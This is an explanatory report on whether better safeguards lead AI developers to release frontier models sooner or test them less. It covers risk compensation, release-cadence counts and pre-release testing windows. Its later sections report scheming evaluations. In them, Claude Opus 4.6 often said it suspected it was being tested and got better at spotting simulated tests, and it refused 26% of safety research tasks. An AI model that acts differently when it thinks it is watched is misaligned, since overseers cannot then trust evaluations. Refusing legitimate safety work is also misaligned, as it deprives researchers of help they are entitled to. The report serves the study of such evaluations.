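# Do safeguards speed up frontier AI releases? The evidence for and against

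## What would it mean for safeguards to speed up AI releases?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available when its developer releases it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build them. The newest models have some abilities that are dangerous if misused, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, or finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or the harm of misuse or misbehaviour. These include training a model to refuse certain requests, using classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones), monitoring what users and models are doing, and limiting who gets access.

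A developer with better safeguards can release the same models on the same dates, so that the whole improvement goes into lowering risk. It can also engage in safety-funded acceleration, using the improvement to release models sooner, more often or after less testing, or to release more capable models than it otherwise would have. This worry predates the companies' published safety policies, the first of which appeared in September 2023. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warned that a better score on a safety metric does not necessarily mean more safety overall, and that work done in the name of safety can sometimes bring AI risks on earlier.

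### The path from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's path to release into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). Internal deployment means the developer uses the model for its own work, often before any public release. At that stage, OpenAI tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) and monitors it closely. External deployment is what most people call release. It can start with a limited release to selected users, followed by a general release to anyone who signs up or pays.

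Safety tests run alongside all of this, in no fixed order. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer reported that outside tests for scheming, situational awareness and cyber-offence came before broad internal use of its model. Another reported that outside tests finished only afterwards. External evaluators, which can be public or private, run these tests, and the terms of their access matter a great deal. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, Anthropic let the evaluators see a great deal but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Developers give their own account in a system card (some companies say model card), a public report on a model's safety tests and safeguards.

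Safeguards affect a launch date through the release gate, a rule that forbids a release until the model meets stated safety conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve developers. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a simple gate. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model unless extra safeguards bring the risk down. Gates like this began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it.

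### Offsetting, and three claims that need separate evidence

Offsetting, also called risk compensation, is the loss of part or all of a safety gain because people respond to it by taking more risk. The usual example is driving. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman found that new vehicle safety laws in the United States had not changed total deaths. People inside cars were less likely to die, but drivers took more chances and put more pedestrians at risk. Later researchers have both replicated and disputed that finding, according to Farnam Street, a website on decision-making. Offsetting can be partial, full or more than full. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, thinks it is usually partial, and suggests it may already have happened in AI through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This training makes models more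 reliable, so it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they would have otherwise.

When someone says that safeguards speed up AI releases, they may mean any of the following:

- Releases have sped up.
- Releases have sped up because of safeguards.
- The speed-up uses up some or all of the safety gain.

Launch dates can show whether releases have sped up, but not why, since cheaper computing or a rival's launch could produce the same dates. Showing that safeguards were the cause requires comparing the actual dates with the ones the developer would have chosen without the safeguards, which nobody can observe. Even if safeguards did speed up a release, most of their safety benefit can remain. For example, if a classifier brought a launch forward by two weeks but prevented 90% of the misuse, the public would still be much safer.

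A company could also use up its whole safety gain while keeping to four launches a year, by launching more dangerous models. Releases could even slow down while safeguards were making each one earlier than it would otherwise have been, if release requirements were getting harder to meet. A flat or rising release count is therefore weak evidence of whether safeguards speed up releases.

### How safeguards could bring a release forward

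**A safeguard can meet a condition for release.** Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are enough, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. The model can have a launch date only after leadership accepts the safeguards. The higher "Critical" threshold also calls for safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach that threshold, in cybersecurity.

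Developers can also change their rules so that safeguards make a release possible. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes in developers' safety frameworks, records that one company changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." Under the later wording, such a model can be released if its mitigations are good enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a similar proposal for pacing the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. Progress in monitoring would then allow more capable models to go ahead.

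Whether safeguards make a release "faster" depends on the comparison. If a company has a gate, meaning it won't release a model without adequate safeguards, better safeguards bring the launch forward. A company with no gate might have launched even earlier, with no safeguards at all. For the question of offsetting, the fair comparison is with a company that has the gate but lacks the safeguard.

**Automation makes testing quicker.** *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers can run automated tests, such as sets of science questions, relatively fast, but that these often give an incomplete view of what a model can do. Expert red-teaming (specialists trying to draw out dangerous behaviour) and uplift studies (trials of how much a model helps people with a task) take longer and go deeper. Using a machine to run the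 same test in a day instead of a week saves time without reducing safety, but safety does suffer if a quick test replaces a slow one that would have found more.

OpenAI uses both kinds. Its governance framework calls for "scalable evaluations" before deployment, which measure stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, and the company then weighs other evidence such as expert red-teaming. It is unclear, though, whether automated testing led to faster releases or the reverse. AiNews, reporting on the 2025 Preparedness Framework, said OpenAI was expanding its automated tests as model updates became more frequent. On that account, OpenAI automated to keep up with updates that were already getting faster. Automation may since have allowed even faster updates, but that would need separate evidence.

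**Confidence in safeguards makes testing seem less necessary.** According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can clear a new model by showing that it performs similarly to an earlier model that specific safeguards made safe, provided the developer applies similar safeguards again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) appears to be an example. OpenAI continued to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk in biology and chemistry, as it had GPT-5, and kept the corresponding safeguards. The addendum is short, but it does include new results, which show that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content.

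Reusing safeguards this way is sensible when the two models are alike. It becomes offsetting when a developer trusts the safeguards enough to skip tests that it would otherwise have run and that would have found a problem. This is probably the hardest of the three routes to document, because a skipped test leaves no result to examine.

Safeguards can also slow developers down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (the running of models) being monitored, and reports that stronger security delayed frontier research. The net effect of a safeguard could be an earlier or a later launch.

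### How much of the gain is lost?

The share of a safety gain that offsetting removes is:

offset share = 1 − (actual fall in risk ÷ fall expected had the schedule stayed the same)

In a hypothetical example, a developer makes four releases a year, each carrying 1 unit of risk, and new safeguards halve the risk per release. If the developer still made four releases, the total risk per year would fall from 4 units to 2. If the safeguards led it to make six releases instead, the total would fall only to 3, which is half the expected reduction.

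| Releases in the year | Total risk | Actual fall from 4 units | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | −1 (a rise) | 150% |

At eight releases the whole gain is gone, and beyond eight the safeguards have left total risk higher than it was.

The break-even point depends heavily on how much the safeguards reduce the risk per release. If they cut it by only 20%, going from four releases a year to five cancels the benefit (5 × 0.8 = 4). If they cut it by 90%, the developer would have to go from four releases a year to forty. Doubling to eight would then give up only about 11% of the reduction in total risk.

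The offset also depends on why the schedule changed. If the developer would have made six releases anyway to match a competitor, the total risk would have been 6 units without safeguards and is 3 with them. The offset is then zero, even though the release count and the risk per release are the same as in the 50% case.

Trammell uses a simple model to show how much of the benefit of safety work could be offset by the release of more capable AI. A single developer chooses a level of capability C after other people have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. A catastrophe is worth zero to the developer, and survival is worth C + k, where k is the value of life without AI. The developer maximises e^(−C/S) × (C + k) by choosing C = S − k. If k is zero, doubling the safety work doubles the capability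 chosen, and the chance of survival stays at e^(−1), about 37%, for any amount of safety work, so the offset is 100%. If k is positive, which Trammell thinks is the more typical case, the developer builds nothing until S exceeds k, and after that more safety work lowers the chance of survival.

This extreme result depends on assuming that the payoff from capability has no ceiling. If there is a ceiling, a developer already close to it has little to gain from further risk, so extra safety work mostly reduces risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a similar condition for competing companies. In its model, competition can cancel a safety gain when companies are holding back well short of the performance they could reach, but the group considers an offset above 100% highly unlikely in practice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and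 Dafoe, 2022) finds something similar for rival states. When they are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the effect of making those technologies safer.

Better safeguards can bring a release forward only if safety concerns would otherwise delay it. Trammell guessed in 2024 that safety concerns were not yet constraining developers much, and that this had a good chance of changing. It does seem to have changed at OpenAI, which wrote in August 2026 that it had temporarily slowed the scaling of its models to meet its own safety standards.

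The formula is more precise than any inputs available for it. Nobody observes the risk of a release in units. The nearest thing is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats even that as an aspiration, given how hard it is to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The formula also counts a minor update and a new generation of model as one release each, although risk per release tends to grow with capability. If the six releases in the example were more capable models carrying 0.6 units each, the total would be 3.6 and the offset 80%. Developers also respond to safety work with a lag, so a calculation made after one year may miss most of the response.

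Some risk builds up with time rather than with each new model, and a count of releases captures neither this risk nor the growth of safety knowledge. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models the pace of research rather than of releases, separates the risk of each step up in capability from the risk that accrues for as long as the world stays at a given level. Slower research leaves the risk of each step unchanged and adds to the risk that accrues over time, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same underlying model, delay reduces risk only if the growth of safety knowledge outweighs the added risk.

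It also leaves out benefits. Trammell points out that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer planes would crash than do now. Safer planes led to more flying and, at least for a time, more crashes, but few people would want to go back. A developer that gives up a third of a safety gain to release a useful medical or scientific model earlier may be making a reasonable choice, although the people who bear the extra risk are not always the ones who benefit.

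## Are frontier models being released more often?

Public launch dates clearly show that OpenAI and Anthropic have released models more often since 2024. It is less clear whether their releases were still speeding up in 2026. The other large developers follow no common trend.

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship releases from seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. In 2023 the seven together released a flagship every 38 days on average. In the first half of 2026 they released one every 8 days. Much of that change came from more companies joining in. If eight companies each release a model every two months, a new one appears about once a week, though no single company is working at anything like that speed. The gaps at individual companies are a better measure, and they shrank too:

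| Average days between flagship releases | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 |

Segreto thinks part of the latest fall was a one-off effect of companies switching from saving up improvements for an annual flagship to releasing smaller updates as they were ready.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (June 2026) tested business professor Ethan Mollick's remark that releases were speeding up at Anthropic and OpenAI but nowhere else. It tracked the number of major releases from each of five developers over rolling four-quarter periods. In the four quarters ending in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had six, OpenAI five, Google four, DeepSeek two and Meta none. Anthropic's rate had roughly tripled since 2023 and OpenAI's had more than doubled. DeepSeek's was steady, Meta's had fallen, and Google's had been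 flat until a burst in 2026.

The two counts agree on Anthropic and OpenAI but not on Google, whose average gap between releases widened in 2026 according to Segreto. Both also list no frontier model from Meta after Llama 4 in April 2025. However, a table of models from the research group Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, with a capability score of about 155. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship two months earlier, scored 156. Muse Spark's omission from the counts therefore looks like an oversight or the result of a very demanding definition of "frontier".

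### How the counting rule changes the answer

SwiftAlerts left out minor updates so that a company could not look faster just by using more version numbers, though its list includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which others might call minor. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) uses a much looser rule and lists 223 releases from ten developers. It shows OpenAI releasing more than twice as many models as Anthropic (63 to 27), while SwiftAlerts shows OpenAI releasing slightly fewer (11 to 13). The two counts cover slightly different periods, but that can't explain the difference.

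Even over a few months, the median gap between releases depends on which models count. According to Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, 56 days after GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 followed 28 days later, and GPT-5.5 another 49 days after that, so the median gap is 49 days. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI also launched two smaller, cheaper models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, on a single day. If that day counts as a release, the median drops to 32.5 days. If neither the small versions nor the coding model count, it rises to 66.5 days.

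Whether to count previews also matters, because Epoch AI's table lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as previews, and excluding them would remove Google's best models from that period. Some models also have more than one plausible date. For OpenAI's o3, the table gives a publication date of December 20, 2024 and a release date of April 16, 2025, 117 days later. Using the earlier date would shorten the gap before o3 and lengthen the gap after it.

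Anthropic's releases show how much the counting rule matters for a single developer. The table below runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, using Epoch AI's dates. The loosest rule counts every new model. A stricter rule counts only models that beat Anthropic's previous best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The third rule counts only the top tier, which after Claude 3.7 Sonnet means the Opus models and Fable 5.

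| What counts as a release | Gaps ending in 2025 (days) | Median | Gaps ending in 2026 (days) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every new model | 87, 75, 55, 16, 40 | 55 | 73, 12, 58, 42, 12 | 42 |
| New best ECI score | 87, 75, 55, 56 | 65.5 | 73, 70, 42, 12 | 56 |
| Top tier only | 87, 75, 111 | 87 | 73, 70, 42, 12 | 56 |

The median gap shrinks under all three rules, by between 15% and 36%. None of them gives the halving that Segreto found, though his count runs five weeks longer. A still stricter rule that counts only new generation numbers can't show a trend, because it leaves just one gap in the whole period, the 383 days between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Fable 5.

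These medians are also based on very few releases. Fable 5 came out 12 days after Claude Opus 4.8. Without it, the 2026 median for new best scores would be 70 days, longer than the 65.5 days of 2025, and Anthropic would appear to have slowed down. Anthropic also gave selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview about two months after Opus 4.6. Counting that limited release, on the other hand, would lower the top-tier median for 2026 to 42 days.

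Other counts also suggest that the acceleration eased after late 2025. The investor Tom Tunguz found no trend in the number of monthly releases from major developers in data starting in November 2025. Keenable's rolling average of the gaps between models that took the lead on benchmarks fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. Releases therefore sped up a lot between 2024 and 2025, but the evidence that they sped up further in 2026 is much weaker.

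### Why release cadence is not the pace of progress

Developers can release models at different rates and still progress at the same pace. For example, four releases in a year that each improve capability by 4 points add up to the same 16-point gain as two releases that each improve it by 8 points.

Release frequency still matters to the public in this example. Suppose both developers space their releases evenly and make the last one at the end of the year. Averaged over the year, the first developer's best available model is 6 points above the starting level, and the second's is 4. More frequent releases give people each improvement sooner, along with its risks, and smaller steps to adjust to.

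The frequency of model releases can skew estimates of how fast capabilities are improving. If a researcher plots each record-breaking model as a point and fits a curve, periods with more releases have more influence on the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with this by drawing a straight line from each record-breaking model to the next and taking a value for every day, so that each day has the same weight. Its main conclusions also held in three other versions of the analysis, which used the record-breaking models alone, the main numbered releases, and the best score available each day.

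The group fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data, from a steady line to one that shoots up towards infinity, and checked how well each predicted later results. Three of its four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023:

- the ECI
- an index of mathematics tests
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete half the time

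Two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others.

The fourth measure, based on unusual coding problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their efforts, so progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

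That analysis dates from April 2026, and later scores are higher but harder to interpret. Globaia's chart shows the top ECI score rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro led with about 155 in December 2025, so the top score rose by about 12 points a year up to then and about 21 points a year afterwards. Much of the difference comes from one jump at the end. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* had GPT-6 Astra in the lead with 166 in September 2026, and the increase from December 2025 to then works out to about 15 points a year. All these rates are approximate because Epoch AI refits the index when it adds models, which can move older scores by a few points.

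Across the field as a whole, more frequent releases seem to mean smaller improvements. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year. According to The Decoder, the lead has changed 17 times since, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, and the gains from one leader to the next have become smaller. Anthropic's gains have grown, however. Its four new best scores between February and November 2025 added 7.8 points in total, and the next four, up to June 2026, added 11.4. Part of that increase may come from the testing, since Epoch AI ran some of the later models at higher reasoning settings.

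OpenAI's record in 2026 shows that release frequency and the rate of improvement don't always change together. In the 133 days after GPT-5.2, it launched versions 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5, and its score for standard (non-Pro) models rose by about 5 points. Over roughly the next 135 days, it launched only two more numbered versions, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the score rose by about 7. The shifts in the index could erase that difference, but there is no sign that progress slowed when launches became less frequent.

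### What public release dates miss

Developers use their models before the public does, sometimes for months. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* says Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, and had still not released it to the public four months later. During that time, Anthropic publicly launched Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Someone following only the launch dates would have seen Anthropic releasing models quickly and would not have known that it was holding Mythos back.

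Anthropic's own scores give a rough idea of the size of the gap. They come from its version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks and isn't directly comparable with the public index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. Anthropic's models had previously gained about 15.7 points a year, so 8 points would be around six months of progress, somewhat less than the essay's title suggests. If the version in use in February was as good as the later preview, Anthropic's staff were working with a model about half a year ahead of the best one the company sold to the public.

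METR's assessment of Anthropic covers a longer period. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

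Including unreleased models changes the shape of the trend more than the headline estimate, which rises only from about 1.7 to about 1.9, a small change given the width of the interval. Scores kept climbing in the later internal models, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this argument was possible with only the public models.

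The figure of 1.9 depends on the method of analysis. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and an estimate of 1.4 when other developers' models are included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure: the estimates for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

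The starting date can matter even more. In Anthropic's estimates, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the new trend begins with Opus 4.5, or 1.9 times the earlier rate. If it begins one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times the earlier rate. Both estimates end with Mythos Preview, so the second is based on a single two-month jump.

OpenAI also appears to have sped up internally while its public launches were becoming less frequent. METR's *Updates* page dates the summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol to June 26, 2026, nine weeks after GPT-5.5 came out. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that the US government was restricting Sol's public release. GPT-6 Astra was generally available by early September. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, then wrote that having Astra before everyone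 else had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him as saying that productivity had jumped so much that his team brought some plans forward by six months. He was promoting his own company's model, and the plans were for products, which need not include new frontier models. Still, his account is direct testimony that a model can speed up a developer's work long before its launch.

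The gap remained in November, when Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies were worried about models their employers had not yet released.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding back a public release can be harmful if development and internal use continue at full speed. The gap then widens between the company's own models and those outsiders can study, and fewer people have access to its most powerful AI. The essay tentatively recommends delaying public release only if the developer also slows down internally. It accepts that competitors can use a released model to speed up their own research, and that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term.

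Some of the offsetting response to better safeguards could therefore be invisible in launch dates. A company that trusts its monitoring might take on more risk by using a powerful new model internally months earlier, or by giving it more autonomy, and still launch it on the original date.

Release frequency is therefore evidence for only the first of the three claims, that releases have sped up. SwiftAlerts mentions more money, better management and a decision to ship more often as possible causes.

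## Has the time for safety testing before release become shorter?

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models for dangerous abilities. GPT-4, released in 2023, was tested for six months. The newspaper had eight sources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), and JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) describes them as OpenAI employees or outside testers. They said the tests had become shorter and less thorough. One current tester called this "reckless", City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports. JikGuard adds that some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities were found only after two months, so a few days of testing would probably have missed them.

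The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports two more specific complaints. The first is that OpenAI had promised to test for misuse by fine-tuning its models, but had reportedly done so only for older, less capable ones. This testing involves training a model further on specialised material to see how much it could help with, say, a biological weapon, and it requires custom datasets and outside experts. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for newer models. The second complaint is that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through development, and then kept changing the model.

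OpenAI defended the shorter tests more than it denied them. It replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework.

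The contrast between six months and a few days is probably exaggerated, though, because the two figures may not measure the same thing. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes GPT-4's system card, which says OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before launch. It doesn't say how long any one of them had the model. So the GPT-4 figure may cover a whole programme of testing, while the later one describes what individual testers got. Not everyone got only days, either. OpenAI launched o3 within a week of the newspaper's report, and METR had spent 15 days on it according to OpenAI, or three weeks according to METR. (The two agree if OpenAI was counting working days.)

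### What the published testing windows show

A testing window is the time between a tester's first access to a model and either the end of testing or the launch. The table gives windows that developers or evaluators have made public, mostly from miclchen's list. The windows for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 run to the launch, and the rest run to the end of testing. The last column assumes a five-day week.

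| Model and launch date | Outside tester | Published time | Working days, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Individual experts | About 2.5 months | 50 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 11 to 15 |
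| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days at most | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | 6 |

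miclchen compiled the list with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 confirms the shortest one.

Nearly all of the fall from 50 working days to 3 took place between May and September 2024, before the Financial Times published its story, and it coincided with a change in who was testing. The GPT-4o figure covers a whole campaign in which OpenAI gave individual experts various versions of the model from early March onwards, and miclchen calculated the 2.5 months from those dates. The later figures are for single organisations. In the 2025 data, the closest equivalent to a campaign is the testing of GPT-5 by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which involved more than 70 experts and lasted "several weeks". Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so it isn't independent, but its testers clearly had more than a few days.

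A fairer comparison follows one evaluator's work with one developer, and it shows no clear steady fall in testing time. METR had about 5 working days with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4.5. That rose to 15 for GPT-5, in the months after the newspaper's report, then fell to 10 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute had about 5 days, then 6, then 3 with Anthropic's models. The US government's testing body, CAISI, had a week for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

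The list ends with GPT-5.5, and the evidence on later models mostly covers who tested them, not how long the testers had. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests by the UK institute on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The institute had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. At the time, Anthropic was offering that model only to selected organisations in the United States, so the lack of testing by the institute may have had more to do with limits on access than with a rush to launch.

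Some testers say that conditions got worse in 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published that July, they said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers. The developer caps its use, so they quickly reach the limit and can't run large tests before the launch. Testers can do less in a week under those conditions than in a week of unrestricted access, and the windows in the table don't show this difference.

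Money is another constraint. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. He said that building it responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

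The testers' accounts are anonymous and give no figures for particular models. Together with the three-day window for Opus 4.6, they make it likely that testing windows got shorter again in 2026, but the evidence is weaker than for the drop in 2024.

### How the windows compare with 20 business days

The usual benchmark for a testing window is 20 business days, which comes from the European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). Companies that sign the code promise to give testing teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk and on how new the test method is, but the code gives the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and most methods. The promise also covers independent outside evaluators.

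AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, has similar but more cautious wording. As miclchen quotes it, "at least 20 business days are often necessary" when evaluators assess substantially novel systems. Neither AEF-1 nor the code sets 20 days as a fixed minimum, and an evaluator who runs a familiar test on a modest update could reasonably need less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the code as requiring at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is stricter than the code's text.

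Even so, most of the published windows are far shorter than the benchmark of 20 business days. The three days for Opus 4.6 are 15% of it, and a one-week window is 25%. GPT-5 comes closest. METR first received a version of the model on July 10, 2025, 20 business days before the launch on August 7. But METR shared its preliminary results on August 1, and it isn't clear whether its access lasted until launch day.

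Charnock and colleagues write that in one to three weeks, testers can try basic prompts and run existing tests, which is enough to find obvious weaknesses and get a rough idea of what a model can do. The testers usually can't invent new tests, build software to help the model perform at its best, or repeat a test that went wrong. This makes them more likely to miss a dangerous capability and can also lead them to report one that isn't there.

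Longer windows have drawbacks too. The developer has to keep staff supporting the testers for longer and may have to delay the launch. The model may also change so much over 20 business days that the testers assess something different from what the public gets. This happened even within the short window for Claude Opus 4.5. The UK institute tested an early snapshot and found that remarks about being tested were less frequent than with Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's system card, such remarks became more common as training continued, and the final model made them about as often as Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI says its checkpoints are nearly identical to its final models, which may be true but shouldn't be assumed.

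More frequent releases make the benchmark harder to meet. Twenty business days is 28 calendar days, or half to two-thirds of the median gap between Anthropic's releases in the first half of 2026. Full testing windows for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 would have overlapped by more than two weeks. An evaluator that also works with OpenAI and Google would need several teams. So even if developers never shortened a window, evaluators could have less staff time for each model.

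### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, meaning the secret pursuit of goals that their developers didn't intend. Anthropic gave it an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and another on Monday, January 26, then released the model on February 5. Apollo has indicated that its testing time was shorter than the 12 days between the first checkpoint and the release.

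In preliminary tests, Apollo found no serious misalignment, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. A model that detects a test may behave well for that reason alone, so good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much more without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic's system card includes a statement, which Apollo helped to write, that Apollo's testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

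In its three working days, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research and found no cases of it. The model did refuse to help with 26% of safety research tasks, down from about 60% for the two previous models. The institute compared the three models on its own set of tasks, so it presumably had most of the material ready. Apollo needed to design something new, and a short window doesn't leave enough time for that.

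The two groups also got different results for how often the model talked about being tested. Apollo observed this a lot, while the institute saw it in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. They used different tests and perhaps different checkpoints, and with more time they might have learned which of these explained the difference. The institute did find, however, that Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at recognising a test when asked. Shown one real and one simulated conversation, it identified the simulated one 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5.

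Time was therefore only part of Apollo's problem. Apollo might have reached a verdict in a week or so if the models had been easier to test. Even 20 business days may not be enough if models keep getting better at recognising tests. As tests become harder to design, evaluators can learn less in the same amount of time.

### What the windows leave out

Published testing windows are a biased sample. miclchen could list only cases where someone disclosed the length, and many models went through outside testing without that disclosure. Google appears on the list once, with "a number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. The direction of the bias is hard to guess, because an evaluator that felt rushed has a reason to report a short window, while a developer may prefer to publish long ones.

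The time an evaluator has access to a model also differs from the time it spends testing. An evaluator that receives a model seven days before launch may lose two of those days to technical problems, or may finish well before the launch. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, finishing two weeks before OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out on April 23. Testing that ends two weeks before launch leaves a developer more time to act on the findings than testing of the same length that ends the day before.

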